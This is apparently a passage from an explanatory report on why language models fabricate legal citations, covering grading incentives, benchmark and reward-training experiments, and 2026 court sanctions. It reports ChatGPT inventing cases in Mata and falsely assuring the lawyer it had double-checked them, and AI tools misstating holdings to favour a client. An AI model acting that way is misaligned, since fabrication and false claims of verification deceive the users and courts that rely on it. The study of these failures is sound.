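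The theorem also concerns base models, and lawyers use models that have been through post-training. So 18.5% is not a prediction about any chatbot.

### When a fact appears more than once

A bigger problem for the singleton explanation is that academic references should seldom be singletons, as Kalai and Vempala pointed out in 2023. People publish to attract attention, and even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV, a university page and several indexes. They concluded that there was "no inherent statistical necessity" for models to invent titles, and suggested that the models might lack the capacity to store them all. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues also expect a low singleton rate for references, note that models have invented them anyway, and suggest that a neural network may represent such facts poorly compared with a database.

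"Why Language Models Hallucinate" distinguishes "poor model" errors from those caused by missing data. Its simplest example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" both times. It can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern models have similar problems. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it processes the word in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

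Niimi (2025) offers evidence in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that a few repetitions are not enough. He asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without a search tool, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 cited a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 cited papers that do not exist. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. It began to improve noticeably at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word.

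Within a reference, GPT-4.1 learned the title and first author earliest and needed far more repetition to learn the journal and page numbers. Niimi's opening example resembles the citations in *Mata*. When he asked for articles on a marketing technique, the model combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real publications into a citation to an article that does not exist.

A paper's citation count is only a rough guide to how often it appears in training text, and Niimi tested one model on one subject. The format of the request may also have encouraged invention. Niimi's prompt told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), a related study of GPT-4.1, acknowledges that requiring structured output with no explanation effectively ruled out "I don't know". Even so, singletons alone do not easily explain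 a threshold of dozens of citations.

Both problems probably affect court decisions. The most obscure decisions appear once in the training data or not at all, while a moderately well-known appeals decision might appear twenty times and still be too rare for the model to reproduce its page number. Later models do seem to have learned lesser-known cases. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, the cases that GPT-4o models cited had a median of 105 later citations, far fewer than those GPT-3.5 cited.

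### Why abstaining never wins under right-or-wrong grading

Developers can train a chatbot to admit that it does not know, so missing or poorly stored data does not force the finished chatbot to invent an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots keep guessing because of how developers grade them.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. The expected score of a guess therefore equals the probability that it is right, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being correct. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero.

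The calculation changes if wrong answers lose points. For a model that has confidence p in an answer, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × penalty

Take a citation that a model holds with 60% confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading its expected score is 0.6, so the model should write it down. With a penalty of 1, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the model should still answer, though it gains less. With a penalty of 9, the score is 0.6 − 3.6 = −3, and "I don't know", at zero, is much better. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

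| Confidence in the citation | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An examiner who wants a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t should set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. For 75%, the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2. The correct value is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the *Nature* version uses.

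Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the confidence threshold in each question. They could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points and "I don't know" loses none. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally match the harm done by a wrong answer, but think this is impractical because the harm varies with the user and the task. In legal research the right threshold would be high, because a lawyer who files an invented case may be fined or lose the client's case, while one who reads "I don't know" loses a few minutes and searches elsewhere.

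### The benchmark survey

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields.

Nine of the ten tests mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a "fair" one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may score lower than a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use models as graders, and these sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

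Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and none of them tests case citations. The researchers also found tests that treat uncertainty better. HELM's wider collection includes questions about social bias for which "I don't know" is the correct answer, and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration as well as accuracy. By early 2026 at least one developer, Anthropic, was penalizing wrong answers. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each one.

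The survey does not show that grading causes models to guess. Developers use benchmarks to test models, and the scores are not necessarily used as rewards in training. OpenAI accepts in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores, so they may discard a change that makes a model more cautious because it appears to make the model worse. The link would be more direct where post-training itself uses a right-or-wrong reward.

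This is plausible, but the mathematics establishes only what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. It can't show that training has taught models to do this, or how much of their guessing results from such training. The same researchers note that post-training has often reduced hallucinations, so other pressures are evidently at work too. Experiments that change only the reward would be better evidence.

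Adding a search tool would not remove the incentive to guess either. If the search finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for reporting that, guessing still gives the model its best expected score. Kalai and colleagues make this point about retrieval in general, and it applies to a legal research tool whose database contains no case supporting the user's position.

### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

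OpenAI illustrated the trade-off with the answers two of its small models gave to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions such as which years a named politician held office.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but made nearly three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5-thinking-mini would average −0.04 and o4-mini −0.51. Both would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

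These figures could simply mean that GPT-5-thinking-mini has less knowledge. The *Nature* version tests this by rerunning both models, once with the plain questions and once with an instruction to make their best guess.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
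| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions came from declining to answer rather than from less knowledge.

The model also seems to have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right. So roughly one in ten of the extra answers were correct, compared with more than four in ten of those it gave without the instruction. A lawyer would want a research tool to withhold answers that unreliable.

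The comparison shows that a developer can greatly reduce errors with a small loss of accuracy, and that the model with fewer errors would then rank lower on accuracy. It doesn't show why the two models differ. OpenAI has not published enough detail about how it trained either one, and GPT-5-mini is newer and may differ in many other ways.

### Telling a model how it will be scored

The *Nature* version also includes an experiment with four leading models of early 2026. Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which changes a developer would adopt. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares the two answers, and declines to answer if they are inconsistent. The method resembles the consistency test that Agrawal and colleagues applied to invented references in a study Kalai co-wrote.

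They tried it with the plain questions, and again with what they call an open rubric, a statement of the scoring rule in the question. Each cell gives the result without the method, then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Average score, told that an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, then 61% | 71%, then 73% | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, then 42% | 50%, then 51% | 0.18, then 0.30 |
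| Grok 4 | 49%, then 36% | 49%, then 51% | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, then 34% | 46%, then 47% | 0.14, then 0.17 |

On plain questions, the method cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The method improved every score when the rule was stated.

The comparison slightly favors open rubrics. When the instructions said to guess, declining to answer made no sense, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains in that column come from this different method and don't show that a method for declining can raise accuracy.

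Without the consistency check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02 when errors carried a one-point penalty that the models were not told about. Stating the penalty raised these scores to 0.18 and 0.22. The models nearly always declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but they did not decline enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

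A warning in the prompt would therefore probably have helped a lawyer using one of these models, but it would not have made the citations safe to file. Few users write such warnings, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this favours tests with no stated rule, which are closer to ordinary use. None of the prompts that Judge Castel quoted from Schwartz's chat history mentioned the consequences of a wrong answer.

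### The objection that the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation entirely. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer, they write, has no internal means of withholding a next token. Its probabilities reflect how densely the training text covers a topic, not whether a statement is true. Where coverage is thin, the model fills the gap with something plausible. On this view, "I don't know" is just a phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, and no reward can teach it to detect when it lacks knowledge.

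Their evidence comes from a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which compares each proposed answer with a structured database and blocks any that the database does not support. They tested it on facts about American rivers and about philosophers, and no false answer got through. They report that without it, the model still produced false answers even when prompts or fine-tuning encouraged it to abstain.

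OpenAI had already rejected the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would never hallucinate if it answered only what those cover and responded "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't fully answer Ackermann and Emanuilov, because the program gets its reliability from a database, much as the Licensing Oracle does. The example refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but not the claim that a transformer on its own must.

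Transformers must produce tokens, but a model can write "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. It also has to do this at the right times. GPT-5-mini largely did, since the answers it withheld were far less likely to be right than those it gave. Researchers have also found internal signals in smaller models that help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For arbitrary facts such as citations, thin coverage in the training text is also a good reason to abstain, so a signal that measures only coverage could still help a model decline at the right times.

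The Licensing Oracle does not settle whether external checking is necessary. A filter that passes only what a correct database confirms will block every false answer, whatever model it is used with, so the experiment shows only that checking is sufficient on two small subjects, which nobody disputed. The unfiltered model's remaining errors show that the incentives tried did not bring errors to zero, but incentives could still have an effect. Results from newer models are also hard to reconcile with the claim that checking is necessary. In a test of Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026) reports that the best models almost never invented a statutory provision when citing from memory.

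*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes a more mathematical claim that hallucination is inevitable. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the corresponding model's answer, so every model is wrong at least once. But the proof counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model must make things up. Whether a case exists is also a different kind of question from those in the proof, because anyone with the right volume can look it up.

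Mohsin and colleagues' argument about capacity is more relevant to citations. A model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, so it will lose some page numbers. This agrees with what Kalai and Vempala suspected about references in 2023. But the limit doesn't prevent a model from declining to answer when it can't recall a fact. Mohsin and colleagues also list right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination.

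Ackermann and Emanuilov argue more convincingly that changing how a model is graded cannot give it a citation it never learned. A lawyer who needs a real case therefore still needs a database. A filter like theirs could have blocked *Varghese*, because no court database would have confirmed the case in early 2023.

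## Testing the two explanations: missing retrieval or rewarded guessing

A language model may invent a case because it has no case law to consult, or because its training made guessing pay better than admitting ignorance. If only one of these were true, experiments should give clearly different results:

| Test | If missing retrieval is the only cause | If rewarded guessing is the only cause |
|---|---|---|
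| Give the model a search tool | Invention stops | Invention continues wherever the search finds nothing |
| Compare models with equal knowledge and no search tool | They invent equally often | They differ, depending on their training |
| Change the reward without adding knowledge | Nothing changes | Invention rises or falls with the reward |

Ackermann and Emanuilov come close to the middle column, while Kalai and colleagues combine the two causes.

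### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues ran the test closest to real legal drafting. They collected court filings that contained fabricated citations, worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them, and gave the 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. One prompt describes a plaintiff who can't afford the filing fee, lists her debts, and asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation. Its instruction to "Cite relevant cases to support the objection" assumes, as Schwartz's prompts did, that such cases exist.

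The researchers looked up more than 8,000 citations produced by the models in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only fabricated citations, such as one that paired the name *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* with the page for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. They did not count real cases that a model had misquoted or misdescribed, so the share of unusable citations was probably higher than the share of fabricated ones.

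About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both figures lower.

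Liu and colleagues list every tool they gave to the citation-checking programs, but they mention no search tool for the drafting experiment. The models therefore probably wrote from their parameters alone. If so, the fall from 25% to 1.23% happened without database access. Better knowledge could explain it, since the GPT-4o models also cited lesser-known cases correctly.

The later rise is harder to attribute to missing knowledge, because GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have learned less case law than GPT-4o. However, OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and a cheaper one may retain less. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and a model that tries to cite more cases it barely knows will get more of them wrong. If GPT-5.1 had a search tool, a rate of 6.57% would be even stronger evidence that access to search alone doesn't stop models from inventing cases.

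All eight models were the defaults for free ChatGPT users, and Princeton CITP limits the conclusion to free and low-cost models. The newest model tested was GPT-5.1, so the experiment doesn't cover the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026.

### Turning search on

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with and without search. They took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, whose 2024 tests had found that legal research tools with retrieval still made many errors. They added 50 modelled on the California bar exam, and put 100 of the questions to each model. After each of the first two answers, another model wrote a follow-up question, so every conversation had three answers. They instructed the models being tested to cite a source for each factual claim.

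An automated judge then picked up to five claims from each answer, searched for the cited source and read it. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source did not support what the model had written. The researchers separated these two kinds of failure for questions about scientific research:

| | GPT-5.2 (thinking mode) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed legal claims, no search | 33.5% | 44.8% |
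| Failed legal claims, with search | 35.6% | 33.0% |
| Wrong references in research answers, no search | 28.1% | 38.6% |
| Wrong references in research answers, with search | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Unsupported content in research answers, no search | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Unsupported content in research answers, with search | 51.6% | 29.5% |

Adding search removed about four in five of the wrong references in the research answers. This is strong evidence for the missing-retrieval explanation, because the model and its training stayed the same and only its access to sources changed. But 6% to 7% of references were still wrong. The automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 97% of references, so its mistakes may account for some of these, though probably not all.

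In law, search helped Claude but made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, whose error rate rose by an amount that could be due to chance. The legal figures combine fabricated and misgrounded citations, so they can't show whether fabrication fell while other errors rose. Ordinary web search also can't open decisions available only on Westlaw or LexisNexis, so a poor result could reflect poor access. A test with a full legal database might turn out better.

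For GPT-5.2, unsupported content fell much less than wrong references did. Fan and colleagues note that the models often could not open the PDF files their searches found. A model with a real title and link but no text can still write a detailed claim about the paper's contents. Lack of access was again part of the problem, but the model could also have limited itself to what it had read.

### When every candidate is wrong

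Demir tested what happens when a search returns plausible results but no correct one. In the multiple-choice test described earlier, Demir removed the correct holding from some passages, and generative models often picked a wrong holding instead of "none of these".

One passage quotes a court that declined to invent a remedy for an appellant and cited *In re Bernal* in support. Demir replaced the real holding with one about claims a party had not raised in time. All six generative models chose the replacement over "none of these". Demir had picked each replacement because its wording resembled the real holding, so the replacements were harder to reject than random wrong answers.

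The experiment also gives two pairs of models that did almost equally well on the original test, where the correct holding was always present:

| Model | Correct on the original test | Chose a wrong holding when none was right | Rejected a holding that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| pplx-decider | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |

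GPT-6 Luna matched holdings to passages about as well as Jev, yet guessed more than twice as often when there was nothing to find. If missing information were the only cause, the two should have guessed about equally often, since both saw the same passage and options. Jev's developer, TypeSafe, trains it to return probabilities that match how often each option is right. Demir attributes Jev's caution to this training. That is plausible, but TypeSafe keeps the details secret and the models differ in other ways. Perplexity's pplx-decider also returns probabilities, and it guessed more often than Gemini.

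A cleaner comparison changes only the cut-off at which one model abstains. At its normal setting, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the passages with no correct holding and wrongly rejected 1.8% of correct holdings. When Demir lowered the probability of "none of these" needed for it to abstain, those figures rose to 57.7% and 4.2%. Since the model itself was unchanged, part of its guessing came from where the cut-off was set.

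Caution also creates extra work, because a lawyer would have to look up every passage in which Jev rejected the right holding. Demir calculated which combination of models would be best if a wrong citation did ten times as much harm as an unnecessary review. For most pairs of models, the best combination sent more than half of the passages to a person, which cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. The factor of ten is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real ratio.

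The low reasoning settings in Demir's test can also matter a great deal. In the legal part of *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2's failure rate without search was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting and 25.7% at the high one. It cited more sources as its reasoning increased, so the improvement did not come from citing less. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. With more reasoning, Demir's rates might therefore fall sharply for some models and hardly at all for others.

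### How often current models guess

The broadest comparison of guessing comes from a benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, with law as one of six subject areas. The questions test what a model can recall. The firm reports accuracy and, separately, what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that were not correct

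The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 400, a model with a rate of 59% would answer 236 wrongly, and a model with a rate of 4% would answer 16 wrongly.

| Model | Question set | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Revised, October 2026 | 59% |
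| LFM3-1.7B | Revised, October 2026 | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised, October 2026 | 4% |

The figures for the original set are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points while the hallucination rate fell by 41, so OpenAI changed how often its model guesses far more than what the model knows. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the table does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

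Knowing more did not make models guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual accuracy, yet it guesses at about fifteen times the rate of Gemini 4 Argon. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, is right on 79% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, is too small to store many facts, but it seldom makes them up.

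These results contradict the prediction that models without the facts must invent them. They don't prove that rewards cause the difference, because the companies publish little about how they train their models. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate is useful only alongside good accuracy. The rate for the most accurate models is also based on harder questions, since the ones they miss are those that almost every model misses.

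Fan and colleagues found another pattern that missing knowledge alone does not explain. They used the same question templates to ask models about real but obscure artworks and research papers and about fictional ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was fictional, and tended to give wrong answers about the obscure real items. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a faint trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right, while a fictional item leaves none.

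That would make obscure real decisions the most dangerous ones to ask about. Some of the invented citations in *Mata* fit this pattern. The one for *In re BDC 56*, for example, had the right name and volume number but the wrong series of reports. The explanation is still a guess. A model might also answer because part of the name looks familiar, regardless of what its training rewarded.

### Changing the reward

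Comparisons between commercial models can't rule out the effects of other changes the developers made. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the reward themselves. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. They varied the reward for "I don't know", which they called r, from one training run to the next.

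A model that is right with probability p expects to earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, by answering. Answering therefore pays only when

p > (1 + r)/2

The researchers trained two small open models, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. These are the results for the larger one, a Qwen model:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Declined |
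|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When "I don't know" earned a reward of −0.5, it never scored higher than guessing. Both models had declined about 7% of the questions before this training, and afterward they declined none. The prompt included an instruction throughout to answer only if certain, but the reward outweighed it. Kalai and colleagues predicted that right-or-wrong grading would have this effect.

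The Qwen model made far fewer errors when the reward for declining was higher, even without access to a database. Between the lowest and highest rewards, wrong answers fell by 29 points and right answers by about 13. The model also got better at choosing what to answer, since the share of its answers that were right rose from 61% to 82%. The smaller model overreacted, declining every question at a reward of 0.3.

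Reward alone did not work on open-ended mathematics problems. The smaller model almost never wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so training had nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". Rewards had an effect after that, with wrong answers falling from 54% to 26% and right ones from 46% to 35%.

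Drafting a brief is also open-ended. If a model never writes "I found no case for this point", training cannot reward it for doing so. The experiments otherwise differ greatly from legal drafting. The models were small, each test had only about 100 questions, and a medical exam question always has a right answer among its options.

Another experiment changed the reward in the opposite direction. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes work by Yin and colleagues, who trained models on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Afterwards the models more often called software tools they did not have, although the training had involved no tools. Ravikumar argues that the models had learned a general habit of always producing an answer. If that is right, training that contains no law could teach a model to invent cases.

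The evidence on reasoning training is mixed, however. Ravikumar also cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training made models 24% worse at abstaining, on average across two pairs of models. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often in its thinking mode, especially on obscure items. The effect seems to depend on what else the developer rewards, but no company has described its rewards in enough detail to check this.

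Ravikumar distinguishes the reward used in training from the scores a company uses to choose which model to release. Jha and Yin tested only training rewards. Their results show that a reward can cause or reduce guessing, but not that public benchmark scores made ChatGPT invent cases.

### Which label fits *Mata*

Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure this is. Fan and colleagues define hallucination by grounding alone, as output that neither the model's training data nor the documents in its input support. By that definition, *Varghese* is a grounding failure whatever caused it, so the definition can't show whether a database or a different reward would have prevented it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) instead sort the explanations by cause, and treat post-training that rewards agreement with the user as a separate source of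 error.

ChatGPT's lack of a case law database best explains the citation numbers in the *Mata* papers, some of which it seems to have pieced together from real citations. But this does not explain why ChatGPT supplied a case at all when it could have said it had none.

An alignment failure would explain that, and also why ChatGPT kept saying the cases were real when Schwartz asked. But a model that had only been pretrained might also have continued his requests with invented cases, because a list of cases usually follows a request for them. Post-training may have failed to remove this behaviour rather than created it.

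A tendency to please the user does not explain the April exhibits well, because the full text of *Petersen* rejected the argument that Mata's lawyers had cited it to support. A model that had learned only to give lawyers what they want should have kept the ruling in their favour.

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates misperceives the world, but they argue that ChatGPT was never meant to describe it. They instead call its output "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

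Indifference to truth fits the contradictions in *Petersen*, the plaintiff in *Varghese* who changes name and claim partway through, and ChatGPT's assurance that it had double-checked. It is weaker as a general account of language models, because it does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses so much more often than Gemini 4 Argon. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a model that declines to answer is also only producing text that its training favoured. That may be true, but then no measurement of error rates could count against their view, and it would not help a developer choose a remedy.

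The two causes explain most of the facts if they acted in sequence. ChatGPT lacked the citation, and nothing in its training made it stop instead of guessing. Fan and colleagues' search results support the first step, and Jha and colleagues' experiments show that the second can happen. But almost any result fits this account, so it is useful only with an estimate of how much each cause contributes. In *HalluHard*, search removed most of the fabricated references, but it removed far fewer of the claims in GPT-5.2's answers that went beyond what a source supports.

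In *Mata*, neither access to case law nor better training would have been enough on its own to solve Schwartz's problem. A search of real case law might have led ChatGPT to *Ireland v. AMR Corp.*, which went against his client. If ChatGPT still tended to supply whatever the prompt asked for, it could then have described *Ireland* as favourable, and the brief would have contained a misgrounded citation instead of a fabricated one. If ChatGPT had been better trained but had no database, it might have answered that it could not name a case, and Schwartz would still have had to go to a law library.

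## Sanctions, court rules and citation checking in 2026

John Farris pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug-trafficking case and appealed his sentence, which the trial judge had increased because of his leading role. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, drafted the appeal with CoCounsel, the AI program in Westlaw. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Tennessee, Ohio and Michigan, put the appeal aside and dealt only with Howe's briefs.

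The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations they could not trace to any legal authority, although the sources Howe named for them were real. Howe had also written that the court reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The court did overturn an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, his other main case, but on a narrow point about counting, and that defendant had admitted supervising others.

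CoCounsel is part of a service that includes both decisions, so lack of access to case law probably does not explain these errors. Both misstatements helped the client, as one would expect from a tool that supplies whatever support a draft needs. The opinion does not establish which documents the program retrieved.

Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded the trial court papers to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He had never used the program for an appeal before, and no court had disciplined him in 40 years. The judges thanked him for his candour and did not fine him, but they refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also rejected the idea that citing real cases excused him. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

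### How penalties changed

Three weeks earlier, the same court had dealt with two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, whose briefs in three appeals over a city fireworks show in Tennessee contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. One was "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647", a number that leads to an unrelated case from another circuit. In the real *Jones v. Hamilton County*, the court upheld the kind of sanction the lawyers were contesting. When the judges ordered them to say whether they had used AI, the lawyers refused, replying that the order was void because a clerk had signed it.

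In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) fined two lawyers $15,000 each over fabricated citations and ordered them to pay the other side's full legal fees and double its costs. The rule on frivolous appeals covers only costs and fees, so he imposed the fines under the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires a finding of bad faith. He based that finding partly on the lawyers' refusal to explain the citations. Bush wrote that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate", given that similar cases continued to appear.

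Fines did not rise everywhere. In September, the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000, the same sum as in *Mata*, for inventing witness testimony, which is arguably worse than inventing a case. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes how he gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other papers, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief for a man serving life for murder then included testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The court also held Aarons in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

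Aarons had supplied the source material, so a lack of documents does not explain the invented witnesses. ChatGPT may have read only part of a long transcript, or the transcript may have contained errors, but the report does not establish which.

Other courts in 2026 combined modest sums with heavier consequences:

- In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations. In October the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.
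- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that he was fined and referred to the state bar.
- The Eleventh Circuit struck parts of a brief in July, awarded fees and referred the lawyer to its conduct committee. He had told the judges only that the material "did not come from a verified review of the cited opinions", according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).
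- In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault in November but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

As in *Mata*, judges paid close attention to what lawyers did after someone found the errors. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) sanctioned a lawyer after finding that she had failed to check an AI-drafted reply brief and had not been forthcoming about it. In August, the same court found a quotation it could not trace to any opinion and called the citations "systematically defective", but it took no action against the lawyer and did not mention AI. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but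 not on how harshly to punish a breach.

### Whether heavier penalties deter

Bush's "continuous stream of cases" shows that fines have not ended fabricated citations, though they may still have deterred some lawyers. If many more lawyers draft with AI each year, the number of filings with fabricated citations can rise even as the average lawyer becomes more careful. The known cases also leave out everyone who was never caught, as UNC Law Library points out.

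Irion and Egli are evidence that even a severe penalty can fail to deter lawyers. In August 2025, while the two were still writing their appeals, a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it. But they were unusually defiant, and most lawyers who are caught apologise.

Another limit is that penalties deter only people who know they are taking a risk, and Howe and Aarons both said they had not understood the tool they were using. Justice Shannon Bacon of New Mexico doubted that any lawyer could still be unaware of the risk, and asked Aarons whether he watched the news. Self-represented litigants, who account for most of the known cases, are less likely to keep up with court decisions about lawyers and usually receive only a warning.

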